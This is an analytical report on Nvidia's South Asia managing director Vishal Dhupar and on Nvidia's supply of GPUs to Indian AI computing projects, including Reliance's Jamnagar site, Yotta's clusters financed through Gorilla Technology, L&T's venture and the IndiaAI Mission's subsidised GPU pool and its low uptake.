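# Vishal Dhupar and Nvidia's role in India's national AI computing deals

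## Vishal Dhupar's job and how Nvidia does business in India

Vishal Dhupar has been Nvidia's managing director for South Asia since 2010 and heads the part of the company that sells in the region. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of the world's graphics processing units (GPUs). These processors do many calculations at once, and AI developers use them to train and run their models. Since 2023, Nvidia's GPUs have gone into most of India's large AI computing projects, including those of the conglomerate Reliance Industries, the data-centre company Yotta Data Services and the government's IndiaAI Mission.

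Before that, he worked in computer and software sales. According to IndiaAI's profile *Vishal Dhupar*, on the government's AI portal, he worked at DCM Data Products, then held sales posts at Digital Equipment and Silicon Graphics before becoming director of sales at Sun Microsystems India. He was then managing director at Autodesk, a design-software company, and at Symantec, a security-software company, where he spent five years. His first title at Nvidia was "MD-Sales and Marketing", according to DQ Week's *NVIDIA appoints Vishal Dhupar as MD*, and he covered India, Sri Lanka, Bangladesh, the Maldives, Nepal and Bhutan. Until then, one sales director had covered India, the Middle East and Africa.

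Dhupar still held the post in February 2026, when he briefed journalists during a government-backed AI summit in New Delhi (Shrikanth G, 2026, *NVIDIA’s India AI Impact Summit pre-brief maps a five-layer stack*). Nvidia's undated staff biography, *Vishal Dhupar*, also lists two advisory roles: chairman of the Telangana AI Mission, in the southern Indian state of Telangana, and member of the World Economic Forum's AI Advisory Council in India.

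### Engineers and sellers

Nvidia had operations in India well before it had much to sell there. According to The Core's *How India’s Talented Engineers Have Powered The Rise Of Companies Like NVIDIA*, Sunil Nanda set up its Bengaluru design centre in 2004 with a little over a hundred colleagues. The company had more than 1,000 Indian employees when Dhupar joined and more than 4,000 by 2024. EMIS's business-data profile, *Nvidia Graphics Private Limited (India)*, puts the Indian subsidiary's headcount at 5,098 in 2025. Revelio Labs' *How many employees does NVIDIA have?* places 18.5% of a worldwide staff of 47,771 in South Asia in June 2026, or about 8,800 people, but this is an outside estimate and covers more than India.

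The staff work in six cities, and the largest known sites are in Bengaluru and Pune. In April 2026 Nvidia began a ten-year lease on about 760,000 square feet in Bengaluru, the largest office commitment by a single tenant in India at the time, according to DIGITIMES Asia's *Nvidia signs record Bengaluru office lease as India AI push accelerates*.

Most of that space is for engineers who work on products Nvidia sells everywhere, a separate business from Dhupar's. An old tax dispute shows how the company divided the two. In an order on the 2009–10 assessment year, the Income Tax Appellate Tribunal described an Indian subsidiary that did research and development for Nvidia International and gave marketing support to Nvidia Singapore. Each paid the subsidiary's costs plus a mark-up. For research and development, the costs were ₹183 crore (a crore is ten million) and the payment was ₹208 crore,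 a mark-up of 13.7%. The case reached the tribunal because the tax office thought this was too little.

The same arrangement probably explains the one revenue figure available for Nvidia in India. The subsidiary had sales of ₹4,626 crore (about $555 million) in the year to March 2024, up from ₹1,898 crore four years earlier, according to Tofler's *NVIDIA GRAPHICS PRIVATE LIMITED*, a summary of its accounts. It recorded no cost of goods and held no inventory, whereas a company importing and reselling GPUs would have both. Pay took up about three-quarters of its sales. So the ₹4,626 crore is best read as what the rest of Nvidia paid for the work of its Indian staff, and the further 31.5% rise that EMIS reports for 2025 is weak evidence of Indian demand for chips. Dhupar, whose title describes a job in the sales organisation, is not among the subsidiary's five listed directors.

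Nvidia has not disclosed the separate figure for how much Indian customers spend on its products. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, came closest at an event in Mumbai in October 2024, when he said, "Today, India as part of Nvidia's revenue is small." Business Standard's *From Reliance to Sarvam, Nvidia sits at the heart of India's AI* (2026) quotes the remark and reports that Nvidia's worldwide revenue had reached $96 billion a quarter by July 2026. Even if all of Yotta's largest order, a little over $2 billion, went to Nvidia, it would be about 2% of one such quarter's revenue.

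Part of Nvidia's sales effort goes into creating future users. Its free programme for start-ups, Inception, has more than 4,000 Indian members, and Dhupar told reporters in February 2026 that roughly 800,000 developers in India build on Nvidia's platform. The start-ups usually rent GPUs rather than buy them, and some, such as the disease-detection company Qure.ai, are clients of the Indian cloud companies that do buy them.

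### From Nvidia to the person who rents a GPU

India's AI clusters began with Nvidia's Ampere and Hopper generations of chips, and their owners are now adding Blackwell, Dhupar said at the same briefing. The Hopper generation includes the H100, the H200 and the GH200, which joins a GPU to a general-purpose processor. Blackwell includes the B200, the B300 (also called Blackwell Ultra) and the GB300. Vera Rubin is the newest generation. Dhupar wrote in *Open for AI*, an October 2024 post on Nvidia's blog, that the company intends to bring out a new platform every year.

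That pace matters to anyone who still has to pay off older machines. Dhupar claimed that the move from Hopper to Blackwell improves energy efficiency 25 times and performance 30 times. If so, a company renting out Blackwells could badly undercut one still renting out Hoppers. Huang, however, told investors in February 2026 that even six-year-old GPUs in the cloud were fully in use and getting more expensive to rent. Both men had an interest in selling Nvidia's chips, and their statements are compatible only while demand exceeds supply, as it did through 2026.

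Companies measure AI data centres in megawatts because electricity and cooling limit how many GPUs a building can hold. In *How PM Modi’s meeting with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang helped Yotta* (Singal, 2024), Yotta's chief executive, Sunil Gupta, said his existing data-centre design could not handle the new equipment, so he was moving to liquid cooling that could handle 40 to 50 kilowatts per rack, the cabinet that holds the servers. At that density, a megawatt runs 20 to 25 racks, not counting the power used for cooling. Indian companies now often announce their plans in gigawatts, each equal to a thousand megawatts.

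In a typical sale, Nvidia first supplies GPUs to a server maker, such as the Indian manufacturer Netweb, which builds servers to a modular Nvidia design. Puri, in *India Fuels Its AI Mission With NVIDIA*, describes a Netweb system made in India that combines four Blackwell GPUs with two Nvidia CPUs. The server maker pays Nvidia and owns the components until it sells the finished machine, so it bears the risk of unsold stock for a short time.

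The cloud partner buys the servers, runs them in a data centre and rents out the computing time. Yotta became the first Indian cloud partner in December 2023, according to Yotta (2023). Most of the capital at stake is the cloud partner's, and it bears the loss if nobody rents the servers. In February 2026, Yotta (2026) put the investment in a cluster of 20,736 B300 GPUs at more than $2 billion, or more than $96,000 per GPU, including its share of the surrounding equipment.

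The industry prices computing by the GPU-hour, the use of one GPU for one hour. If a GPU costs $96,000 and runs around the clock for four years, its owner has to charge about $2.75 an hour to recover the purchase price, before paying for electricity, staff or interest. If the GPU is idle half the time, the owner has to charge about $5.50 for each hour of use. The building can belong to another company. E2E Networks, another cloud partner, is installing its Blackwell cluster in a Chennai data centre owned by the engineering group Larsen & Toubro (L&T).

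The last party is the customer, such as Sarvam, a start-up that trained its Indian-language models on H100s rented through Yotta and other partners. It pays for computing time and owns no hardware. Yotta rents out its GPUs by the hour or on long reservations. An hourly customer can leave at the end of a project, so Yotta bears the risk that its GPUs will sit idle. A customer with a reservation normally takes on that risk by promising to pay for the whole term, even if it doesn't use the GPUs.

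Nvidia is paid for the hardware long before any of this happens, but it can later become a customer itself. Its cloud service, DGX Cloud, can run on machines that a partner owns. Under a four-year agreement worth more than $1 billion, Nvidia is to run DGX Cloud inside Yotta's B300 cluster. Yotta buys the GPUs, and Nvidia then pays to use some of them. The contract is worth about half of what the cluster costs, which makes the purchase much less risky for Yotta. The arrangement also means that part of the demand for Nvidia's chips in India comes from Nvidia, so such orders may overstate how much computing India needs when the company or its partners cite them as evidence.

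### Tata, Larsen & Toubro and AM Intelligence

Reliance and Yotta are the best-known buyers, but there are others. The Tata group agreed to a partnership with Nvidia in 2023. By October 2024, according to Dhupar's post, the group's subsidiary Tata Communications was starting a "large-scale deployment" of Hopper GPUs for its public cloud and planned to add Blackwell in 2025. He did not say how many GPUs were involved. AM Intelligence has ordered about 9,000 Vera Rubin units.

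L&T's planned project is larger but less clearly defined. Larsen & Toubro's *L&T Teaming with NVIDIA to Build India's Largest Gigawatt-Scale AI Factory* (2026) announces a "proposed venture" to build gigawatt-scale data centres. The first steps are an expansion of up to 30 megawatts at its Chennai campus and a new 40-megawatt site in Mumbai, together at most 7% of a gigawatt.

On present evidence, Nvidia is L&T's supplier in this project rather than a part-owner. Several reports, including Goreja's *L&T, Nvidia to set up gigawatt-scale AI data centre infrastructure in India*, called it a joint venture, which suggests that Nvidia owns part of it. But L&T's announcement doesn't mention shares. It says that L&T will provide engineering and construction, and Nvidia will provide GPUs, networking and software. Business Standard also uses the words "joint venture", but the same article calls Nvidia's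 purchase of a stake in Sarvam in August 2026 its first investment in an Indian company. If that is right, Nvidia held no equity in an L&T venture during the first six months after the announcement, though it may have taken some since or may yet do so.

The project produced a firm order within those six months. Larsen & Toubro (2026) told the Indian stock exchanges on August 13 that it would deploy 10,000 B300 GPUs in Chennai for Together AI, an American cloud company. L&T put the order in its "mega" class, which runs from ₹10,000 crore to ₹15,000 crore, or very roughly $1.1 billion to $1.6 billion. LTN Compute, a subsidiary of L&T's data-centre business, Vyoma.AI, is responsible for the order. In February L&T had presented the venture as "sovereign" infrastructure, meaning that India could build and run AI on its own soil, but its first big customer is a foreign company that will resell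 the capacity to AI developers.

### Dhupar's part in the deals

The announcements of the largest deals do not name Dhupar. When Nvidia (2023) announced its agreement with Reliance, it quoted Huang, Reliance's chairman Mukesh Ambani, and Akash Ambani, who chairs Reliance's telecoms arm. Yotta's December 2023 release quotes Jay Puri, who, according to Nvidia, runs the company's sales and partnerships worldwide. Huang spoke for Nvidia in both Yotta's and L&T's releases of February 2026.

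Gupta's account of how Yotta came to order its first 16,000 H100s does not mention Dhupar either. Gupta told Singal that Prime Minister Narendra Modi asked Huang for help with AI when they met in September 2023, that Huang offered technology and support to local providers, and that Yotta "took the first step and placed the order". This is the buyer's account, and it flatters everyone involved. It explains why Nvidia was willing to supply an Indian company during a worldwide shortage, but not how the two sides settled the price, quantity and delivery dates.

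Dhupar does appear in the work around the deals. CIO&Leader's *Nvidia and Yotta Data Services join forces to drive AI-powered innovation* reported that he said at a start-up event in New Delhi in 2024 that Nvidia planned to work with more businesses to bring GPUs to India. That October he wrote the blog post setting out what Yotta, Tata Communications, E2E and Netweb were building, and predicted that India would end the year with nearly ten times the Nvidia GPUs it had 18 months before. In February 2026 he briefed reporters on the new Yotta, L&T and E2E projects. This fits IndiaAI's description of his job as carrying out Nvidia's strategy and building up its partnerships in the subcontinent.

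Dhupar's absence from the releases is weak evidence about his role in the deals. Companies usually quote the most senior person available, and a regional head of sales may well have spent months on an order before his chief executive announced it. This is a guess based on how such companies tend to work. The contracts are private and the announcements name no negotiators, so nobody outside the companies can tell whether Dhupar won these orders, helped with them or mainly looked after the customers once Huang and Puri had agreed the terms.

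## The Reliance and Yotta deals: what was promised and what was delivered

Reliance and Yotta have both announced quantities and dates for their projects, which makes it possible to compare their plans with what happened later. The comparison is clearer if it separates five stages: announcing a project, ordering the GPUs, taking delivery, getting them running and finding customers who use them. The later stages can take months. Jay Chandan, chief executive of Gorilla Technology, which supplies GPUs to Yotta, told investors in August 2026 that workers must install, power and test hardware after it arrives, and that the customer must then accept it. He expected testing alone to take 20 to 30 days for one project, according to Benzinga's *Gorilla Tech Gr Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026).

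### Reliance and the Jamnagar site

In September 2023, Nvidia and Reliance agreed to develop a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, trained on India's languages. They also planned to build AI infrastructure more than ten times as powerful as India's fastest supercomputer. Nvidia was to provide access to its GH200 chips and to DGX Cloud. Jio, Reliance's telecoms arm, was to carry out the work in data centres that would "eventually expand to 2,000 MW". The companies gave no number of GPUs, price or completion date, so the agreement does not show that Reliance had ordered anything.

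The plan became more specific in October 2024, when the two companies said at Nvidia's event in Mumbai that Nvidia would supply Blackwell chips for a one-gigawatt data centre. Reliance was to build it at Jamnagar, in the western state of Gujarat.

In June 2026, Mukesh Ambani told shareholders that Reliance would commission the first 120 megawatts at Jamnagar by the end of the year (Yadav, *Reliance AGM 2026*, 2026). Business Today's *Reliance Intelligence is building a sovereign AI backbone in Jamnagar* (2026) quotes Akash Ambani giving the same target. The 120 megawatts are 12% of the gigawatt announced in 2024 and 6% of the 2,000 megawatts announced in 2023.

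Mukesh Ambani also said that Reliance was already deploying GB300s, which suggests that some had arrived by June. He said the initial fleet was equal to more than 75,000 H100s for inference (running a finished model for users). He added that the site could grow to more than 200,000 "H100-equivalents" with all 120 megawatts in operation.

The number of physical GPUs depends on how many H100s Reliance equates to one GB300. If it used Dhupar's claim that Blackwell performs 30 times better than Hopper, 75,000 equivalents would be only 2,500 GPUs. A lower ratio is more likely. Yotta plans to put 50,000 of Nvidia's newest GPUs into a data centre also rated at 120 megawatts. If Reliance fits about as many into its own, each would count as four H100s and the initial fleet would be about 19,000 GPUs. This is a rough guess because the two companies are using different chips.

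No one has publicly confirmed that the 120 megawatts are running. On November 12, 2026, Ruchica S found in *Nvidia After Jensen Huang. Are India's AI Chip Deals on Track?* that the available documents on Reliance set out partnerships, proposed capacity and milestones. In early December Reliance still had a few weeks to meet its target.

Almost three years after the agreement, there was no public sign that Reliance and Nvidia had finished the language model. Akash Ambani told shareholders in June that Reliance was developing AI services in 22 Indian languages, which would work directly in each language instead of translating from English. Yadav lists planned products for small businesses, health care, education and farming, several of them similar to uses Nvidia and Reliance described in 2023. But Reliance could build such services on another company's model, and Yadav doesn't mention any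 model that Reliance had trained with Nvidia.

Reliance is also building a separate 168-megawatt data centre at Jamnagar, which Meta will lease. Constantin (2026), in *Meta strikes its first India data-centre deal with Reliance*, reports that Meta will pay the full cost of the site's power and water and has an option to expand. This capacity should not count towards the 120 megawatts. It also isn't evidence that Reliance has placed an order with Nvidia, because large tenants usually choose and install their own machines.

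### Yotta's plan for 32,768 GPUs

Yotta's project was further along when the company announced it. In December 2023 Yotta said it had already placed "a large order" for H100s. It planned to have 4,096 in operation by January 2024 and 16,384 by June 2024, and to reach 32,768 GPUs by the end of 2025. The first 16,384 were to go into NM1, its data centre in Navi Mumbai, and a similar number into D1, in Greater Noida near Delhi.

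The hardware arrived after the January date. Yotta received more than 4,000 H100s on March 14, 2024, according to Yotta (2024), and kept its target for the end of 2025.

Some time before December 2025, Yotta's chief executive, Sunil Gupta, put the company's GPU count at 8,000 H100s and 1,000 L40s, a less powerful model. The Mainstream's *Yotta Orders 8,000 NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs to Power India’s AI Growth* reports this count and a $1.5 billion order for about 8,000 B200s, which Gupta said would be "up and live" by December and January. The order works out at more than $180,000 per GPU, nearly twice the price Yotta later gave for the newer B300, so the two prices probably don't cover the same things.

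In February 2026 Yotta had just over 10,000 GPUs in production and expected another 8,000 to go live within the next quarter, according to CRN Asia's *Yotta to deploy 20,736 Nvidia Blackwell Ultra GPUs*. Those 8,000 are probably the B200s, in which case they were late too. Yotta was running a little under a third of the 32,768 GPUs it had planned to have by December 2025. A shortage of chips, money or customers could have caused the gap, but these figures don't show which.

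Nvidia's figure is much higher than Gupta's. Nvidia's undated case study, *Yotta Built India's First Sovereign AI Infrastructure With Shakti Cloud*, puts "over 16,000 H100 GPUs" in Shakti Cloud, Yotta's AI service. It refers to the end of 2025 as still in the future, so Nvidia must have written it before then. Yotta could hardly have had 16,000 H100s running in 2025 if it had just over 10,000 GPUs of all kinds in February 2026. Gupta's count is more believable, and Nvidia's looks like the number Yotta had planned or ordered.

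### What the TOP500 ranking shows

TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers that comes out twice a year, offers a partial check on these claims. TOP500's *Shakti Cloud, Yotta Data Services Private Limited* lists one Yotta system with 294,336 "cores". It consists of Dell servers that each hold two 56-core processors and eight H100s. The ranking also counts the 132 computing units inside each H100 as cores, which makes it possible to work out the number of servers:

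- Each server has 2 × 56 = 112 processor cores and 8 × 132 = 1,056 GPU units, or 1,168 in total.
- 294,336 ÷ 1,168 = 252 servers, with no remainder.
- 252 servers with eight GPUs each hold 2,016 GPUs.

The system's theoretical top speed supports this result. TOP500 lists it as 102.82 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second). Dividing the unrounded figure by 2,016 gives exactly 51 trillion calculations a second per GPU. This is the second division to come out exact, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

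Still, the number of GPUs is inferred for one system that Yotta put through the test, not for its whole fleet. Owners don't have to test all their machines, and it would be awkward to do so while customers are renting them. The result is compatible with Gupta's 8,000 H100s.

When the first GPUs arrived in March 2024, Yotta said that they would power "the world's 10th fastest supercomputer". Its system placed 28th in the world ranking in November 2025 and 32nd in June 2026, with a measured speed of 84.31 petaflops. The claim had some basis when Yotta made it, because tenth place then took about 95 petaflops, and 4,096 H100s would reach about 171 if speed grew in proportion to their number. But Yotta appeared on the list only later, with about half that many GPUs, after other countries and companies had built larger machines.

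Yotta's 2023 announcement also advertised 16 exaflops of "AI computing power", about 190 times the speed in the TOP500 ranking. Most of the difference arises because the TOP500 test uses 64-bit numbers, as scientific simulations often do, while AI models can use much shorter numbers, which GPUs process far faster. The two figures are therefore not comparable, and the larger one is little help in estimating how many GPUs Yotta had.

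### The B300 cluster and Nvidia's contract

Yotta announced its cluster of 20,736 B300s in February 2026, before reaching its 2025 target. The cluster was to go live by August at D2, a 60-megawatt data centre in Greater Noida. DGX Cloud is to use part of it under Nvidia's four-year contract for more than $1 billion. CRN Asia reports that DGX Cloud had already been running on Yotta's GPUs for about a year.

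Gorilla Technology (2026) said in April that it expected Nvidia to account for "roughly half of the offtake", the computing capacity that customers have agreed to take. Rediff's *Gorilla Technology Boosts AI Infrastructure Collaboration With Yotta* (2026) gave the same figure. Half of the 20,736 GPUs is 10,368, which provide about 363 million GPU-hours over four years, so a payment of $1 billion comes to about $2.75 per GPU-hour.

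At that price Nvidia would pay about half the cost of the cluster for half its capacity, which would cover the hardware it uses but not electricity, staff or interest. Yotta would have to make its profit from whatever Nvidia pays above $1 billion, or from renting out the same GPUs after the four years end.

Because Nvidia is both a supplier and a customer of the cluster, it receives most of its income from the project well before it pays most of the cost. Yotta has set aside more than 10,000 of the B300s for the IndiaAI Mission, so Nvidia and the Indian government together account for nearly the whole cluster. Very little of the cluster depends on demand from private Indian customers, except those who come through DGX Cloud.

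### Gorilla Technology and the missed dates

Yotta does not appear to be paying for most of this hardware up front. In March 2026 Gorilla Technology (2026), a London company that also sells security and network software, agreed to provide about 640 servers with more than 5,000 B200s for Yotta to install and operate at NM1. It is unclear whether these are among the roughly 8,000 B200s that Gupta had promised for the winter. In April Gorilla extended the arrangement to the 20,736 B300s and valued the contracts for them at about $2.8 billion.

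This puts another company between Nvidia and the person who rents a GPU. Gorilla's finance chief, Bruce Bauer, told investors in August that Gorilla was paying for Yotta's equipment with its own cash and loans, and would depreciate it over five years. Chandan said customers pay Gorilla a flat fee whether or not they use the machines. If Yotta's contract works this way, Yotta rents the GPUs from Gorilla and then rents them to its own customers. Yotta would avoid most of the initial cost but would still lose money if the GPUs sat idle.

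The prices leave little room for profit. If the $2.8 billion covers five years, the usual length of Gorilla's contracts, Yotta is paying about $3.08 a GPU-hour and would receive about $2.75 from Nvidia. These figures are too rough to prove that Yotta loses money on Nvidia's half, because the Gorilla contract may run longer or include other services, and "over $1 billion" may mean well over. Otherwise, Yotta needs its other customers to pay considerably more than Nvidia does.

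Gorilla is small for a project of this size, with revenue of $78.4 million in the first half of 2026 and $179.4 million in cash at the end of June. Rallies' *Gorilla Technology Lands $2 Billion AI Infrastructure Deal for Yotta Project* reports a $2 billion contract under which Supermicro, an American server maker, is to supply all 20,736 B300s and 5,120 B200s. If that report is right, the B300s have at least reached the "ordered" stage.

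The timetable for them has slipped repeatedly, and the companies have used different milestones. Yotta's original date, August, was for a cluster that customers could use. In April Gorilla expected to complete the deployment by September 30. On August 24 Chandan said the manufacturer was still making the equipment and needed another 25 to 30 days. Bauer added that Gorilla had split the B300s into two batches and had a firm delivery schedule for only one. Chandan expected that batch to be complete by the end of November, along with the B200s. Some of the B200s were still on a plane, although Gorilla had said in April that it would finish delivering them by the end of July.

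On the same call, Chandan said the B300 equipment was being manufactured about eight weeks early. Yotta had planned to open the cluster in August, so this could only be early against a later schedule. Ruchica S reports that he later told Zacks Small Cap Research he expected the first deliveries in mid-October and aimed to have all 20,736 GPUs delivered and deployed by the end of November.

Chandan told investors that Yotta's data centres were ready but that GPUs, ordinary processors, memory and storage were in short supply. Bauer said that Gorilla had turned down some early loan offers because of their terms, and that suppliers had then asked for faster payment, which forced Gorilla to redo some of the arrangements. In late August, Gorilla had still not completed the main loan for the B300s.

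Gorilla Technology (2026) reported on November 19 that it had spent about $218 million on property and equipment between July and September. That is about a tenth of the reported Supermicro contract, and Gorilla was also buying equipment for other projects, so most of the money for the B300s had probably not changed hands by the end of September, unless lenders paid suppliers directly. This is consistent with deliveries starting in October. By early December, neither company was known to have confirmed that all the B300s had arrived or that any were running for customers.

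### The next order

By then Yotta had announced a much larger plan. In late August 2026 Gupta said the company was "in the process of ordering" 50,000 Vera Rubin GPUs and 45,000 GB300s, according to Business Standard's *Yotta to order 50K Nvidia Vera Rubin GPUs* (2026). He expected deliveries between March and June 2027 and planned to put the GPUs into service between May and August at D4, a new 120-megawatt data centre. The order would be the largest in India so far, but by Gupta's description Yotta had not yet placed it. AM Intelligence, by contrast, has a binding order for 9,000 Vera Rubins.

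Gupta said the Vera Rubins would cost about $7.5 billion with networking and other equipment, or $150,000 per GPU, plus $750 million for construction. He gave no separate price for the GB300s, but at the B300's price of about $96,000 each, they would add roughly $4.3 billion and bring the total to more than $12 billion. He did not say who would pay for it. Yotta was then relying on Gorilla to finance a cluster costing about a sixth as much.

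D4 also probably could not hold all 95,000 GPUs. Its 120 megawatts would allow about 1.26 kilowatts per GPU, including cooling and networking, while a GB300 alone can draw about 1.4 kilowatts. Yotta would probably have to put many of the GB300s elsewhere.

The dates also conflict with an earlier target. In February Yotta said it would pass 80,000 GPUs in the 2027 financial year, which ends in March 2027. The GPUs it had in production in February, the 8,000 due soon afterwards and the B300 cluster total about 39,000, or roughly 44,000 if Gorilla's B200s are additional. Yotta would need about 36,000 to 41,000 more by the end of March, the month it expects deliveries of the new order to begin.

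## The IndiaAI Mission: how the state buys computing time, and Nvidia's share

The Indian government approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of ₹10,372 crore over five years. More than 40% of that, or at least ₹4,100 crore, is for computing, according to an analysis by the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, cited in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (Sahdev, 2026).

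The state mostly uses this money to subsidise GPU rentals rather than to buy chips. It approves private companies that own GPUs or promise to install them, fixes the rent they can charge, and pays part of that rent for approved users. One exception is a machine of about 1.1 exaflops for a government data centre in Delhi. The government had ordered it by August 2026, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026).

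Nvidia is not one of the bidders, but it supplies most of the hardware they offer.

### From the bid to the user's bill

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) invited offers in August 2024. Nineteen companies responded and ten passed the technical review, according to MeitY's *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025). Each of the ten listed the types of GPU it could supply and an hourly price for each, usually lower for longer reservations. The lowest bid for a type became its L1 price, which other companies had to match to supply that type. Approval lasts three years, with a possible fourth.

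E2E Networks set the L1 price for the H100 SXM, the version common in large training clusters, by bidding ₹170 an hour on demand and ₹139 on a six-month reservation. Yotta had to accept E2E's price to take part, although it has offered the programme 8,192 H100s, compared with 716 of all versions from E2E.

Start-ups, small businesses, researchers, students and government bodies apply for computing time through an online portal. According to Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India* (2026), start-ups need official recognition and experience with AI. Researchers need an h-index of at least 5 (five papers cited at least five times each) or equivalent citations.

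Applicants submit a project proposal and an estimated bill. IndiaAI, which runs the programme for MeitY, automatically approves requests for fewer than 5,000 GPU-hours, enough to run a server with eight GPUs for 26 days. A committee decides on larger requests once a month. Successful applicants have 30 days to start, and they pay the provider whatever the subsidy doesn't cover.

The state pays up to 40% of the price of computing time. MeitY's *Current Status of AI Hardware Infrastructure* (2025) gives an average price of ₹115.85 per GPU-hour after the first bidding round, so a user who gets the full subsidy pays about ₹70. The government usually quotes about ₹65. The second round probably explains the difference, because MeitY's *India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025) shows that many L1 (lowest-bid) prices fell by a tenth. A 10% cut to every price would lower the user's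 average to about ₹63.

The average includes many small chips, and the ones that matter for training large models cost more. In July 2025 the government put the subsidised price of an H100 at ₹92 an hour, about a dollar, according to The Morung Express' *IndiaAI Mission*. This is the second round's on-demand price of ₹153 less the 40% subsidy. Yotta's L1 price for a B200 was ₹323 an hour, or about ₹194 after the same subsidy.

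MeitY also publishes the discount from "market prices", which is much less informative. Its first-round price list put the market price of one H100 SXM at ₹480 an hour, but eight together at ₹11,208, or ₹1,401 each. E2E bid ₹170 per GPU in both cases, so its discount was 65% for one GPU and 88% for eight.

### Nvidia's share of the pool

IndiaAI publishes a table of the chips that 14 companies have offered. Added up by manufacturer, they come to:

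| Maker | Units offered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 36,861 | 81.8% |
| Google | 5,548 | 12.3% |
| AMD | 1,224 | 2.7% |
| Amazon | 1,200 | 2.7% |
| Intel | 248 | 0.6% |
| Total | 45,081 | |

The government calls all of these chips GPUs, although Google's, Amazon's and Intel's are other kinds of AI processor. Only the Nvidia and AMD chips are GPUs in the strict sense, and 97% of those are Nvidia's. All of Google's chips come from two bidders that resell its cloud service.

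Yotta offered 17,408 units, 39% of the total, all of them Nvidia's. Reliance's Jio offered 1,000, of which 752 are Nvidia H200s and the rest are AMD's, so Reliance has a very small part in the state programme.

Counting units gives a small L4 the same weight as a B200, which rents for about seven times as much. Weighting each chip by its second-round L1 price roughly corrects for this. Google's chips have no listed price, but Nvidia accounts for 95% of the weighted total for the rest, and Yotta's B200s and H100s make up more than half of that total. Nvidia's position in the programme therefore depends heavily on one customer.

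These are still offers. In March 2026 the government told Parliament that it had onboarded 38,231 GPUs, according to IANS (2026), but it didn't break the number down by maker. If all of those GPUs are among the 45,081 in the table, Nvidia's share of them is between 78% and 96%.

### How many of the GPUs are running

In February 2025 MeitY told Parliament that 14,461 of the 18,693 GPUs in the first round were installed and ready to use. By June about 17,300 were installed, out of 34,333 approved in two rounds, according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission*. The number approved had nearly doubled in four months, while the number installed had grown by about a fifth.

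Jio and CtrlS, a data-centre company, had not yet deployed any of the units they had offered. Both said they had until August 7, 2025, six months after their letters of intent. Together they had offered only about 2,000 units, so they account for little of the gap.

Yotta had just over 10,000 GPUs in production in February 2026. Even if all of them were reserved for the mission, that was at least 7,000 fewer than Yotta had offered it. The second-round total appears to include Yotta's 8,192 B200s, which were still being brought into service at the time. The government's March count of 38,231 GPUs therefore probably included thousands that nobody could use yet.

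The government has kept publishing the total number of chips onboarded, which a Digital India page last updated in November 2026 lists as more than 38,000. There is no comparable public figure for how many are running.

### Low use and long waits

By August 2026 the government had sanctioned 9.3 million GPU-hours for 237 projects, ANI reported. That is less than 3% of the roughly 335 million GPU-hours that all 38,231 GPUs could supply by running for a year. Of the 190 projects approved by March, 78 belonged to government bodies and 76 to start-ups and small businesses.

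This total almost certainly leaves out the large model builders. Sarvam's allocation of 4,096 H100s for six months comes to nearly 18 million GPU-hours, almost twice the total for all 237 projects. Adding Sarvam would raise the share to about 8% of a year's capacity, and the state supports other model builders too.

A count of GPUs gives a higher figure. According to a letter from IndiaAI to its providers, reported by the Economic Times and relayed by the personal website veda.ng, the companies had committed 33,099 GPUs, IndiaAI had assigned 12,638 of them to users, and users were running 7,418, or 22% of those committed. telecomlive's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026) agrees, putting use at a fifth in March. Takshashila had counted 15,114 GPUs "in use" a month earlier. That is closer to the number assigned, and may include GPUs that providers were holding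 for users who had not started. For example, Yotta's chief executive told The Mainstream that the company was keeping 1,536 GPUs reserved for Soket, another start-up building a model.

In October 2026 a senior official said there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now", according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). The government was therefore likely to encourage the companies to sell their computing time abroad at commercial rates until Indian demand rose.

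Two weeks later, founders and investors described the opposite problem, long waits for GPUs, in Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026). Sheetal Lalwani, co-founder of the payments company Juspay, said suppliers had promised its GPUs in three to six months. The founder of CynLr, a robotics company, said a whole team could wait three or four months for a single card.

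Both accounts can be true because they concern different supplies of GPUs. Lalwani and CynLr's founder wanted GPUs under their own control for as long as they needed them. The mission offers time on someone else's machines for an approved project, and a company of Juspay's size may not qualify. Some of the GPUs in the pool also weren't running, so more demand could not have increased their use.

The terms put off other users. In *India's AI compute race*, Singh (2026) reports an estimate by Abhijeet Kate of the consultancy digiCloud Solutions that more than 60% of the start-ups asking for access wanted GPUs for inference. A chatbot with paying customers has to run every day, and Kate complained of short contracts, uncertain prices and a seven-day limit on leases. The head of a research company at the Indian Institute of Science told Singh that many of the available GPUs suit inference better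 than training large models. IndiaAI's table doesn't support this for the chips on offer, 72% of which are H100s, H200s or B200s, but the mix in use may be different.

Price can also be a problem, even with the subsidy. Rahul Agarwalla of SenseAI Ventures, an investment firm, told Business Standard that early-stage start-ups get enough computing credits that cost isn't an issue in their first year. A start-up with free time on a commercial cloud has little reason to write a proposal, wait for a committee and pay 60% of the bill. If L1 prices are far below commercial ones, as the officials said, providers also have an incentive to rent their spare GPUs outside the programme, where they will earn more.

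A lack of budget is less likely to explain the low use. At the average price, the state's 40% comes to about ₹46 per GPU-hour, so the subsidy on 9.3 million hours would be about ₹43 crore, roughly 1% of the computing budget. The full budget could subsidise every onboarded GPU around the clock for more than two and a half years. But the money has been slow to arrive, which could be a result of low use or one of its causes. IndiaAI had received ₹401 crore for all its work by February 2026, according to veda.ng, which cites a reply to Parliament.

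### Five years of guaranteed rent

The fourth round of bidding changes who pays for idle GPUs. Nine companies reached the technical stage, including Yotta, E2E and Tata Communications. Bidders warned that rising costs and short contracts made large investments hard to sustain. At the B200's L1 price of ₹323 an hour, a B300 rented for every hour of a year would earn about $30,000, less than a third of what Yotta says each one costs with its surrounding equipment.

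MeitY has responded by promising to buy five years of GPU time from the winners and allocate it to users as they apply, an official told Business Standard. Under the new terms, the state bears the loss when nobody rents the machines, and the provider can show lenders a guaranteed income before it orders the hardware. Nvidia also gains if the guarantee leads to orders its customers could not otherwise have financed.

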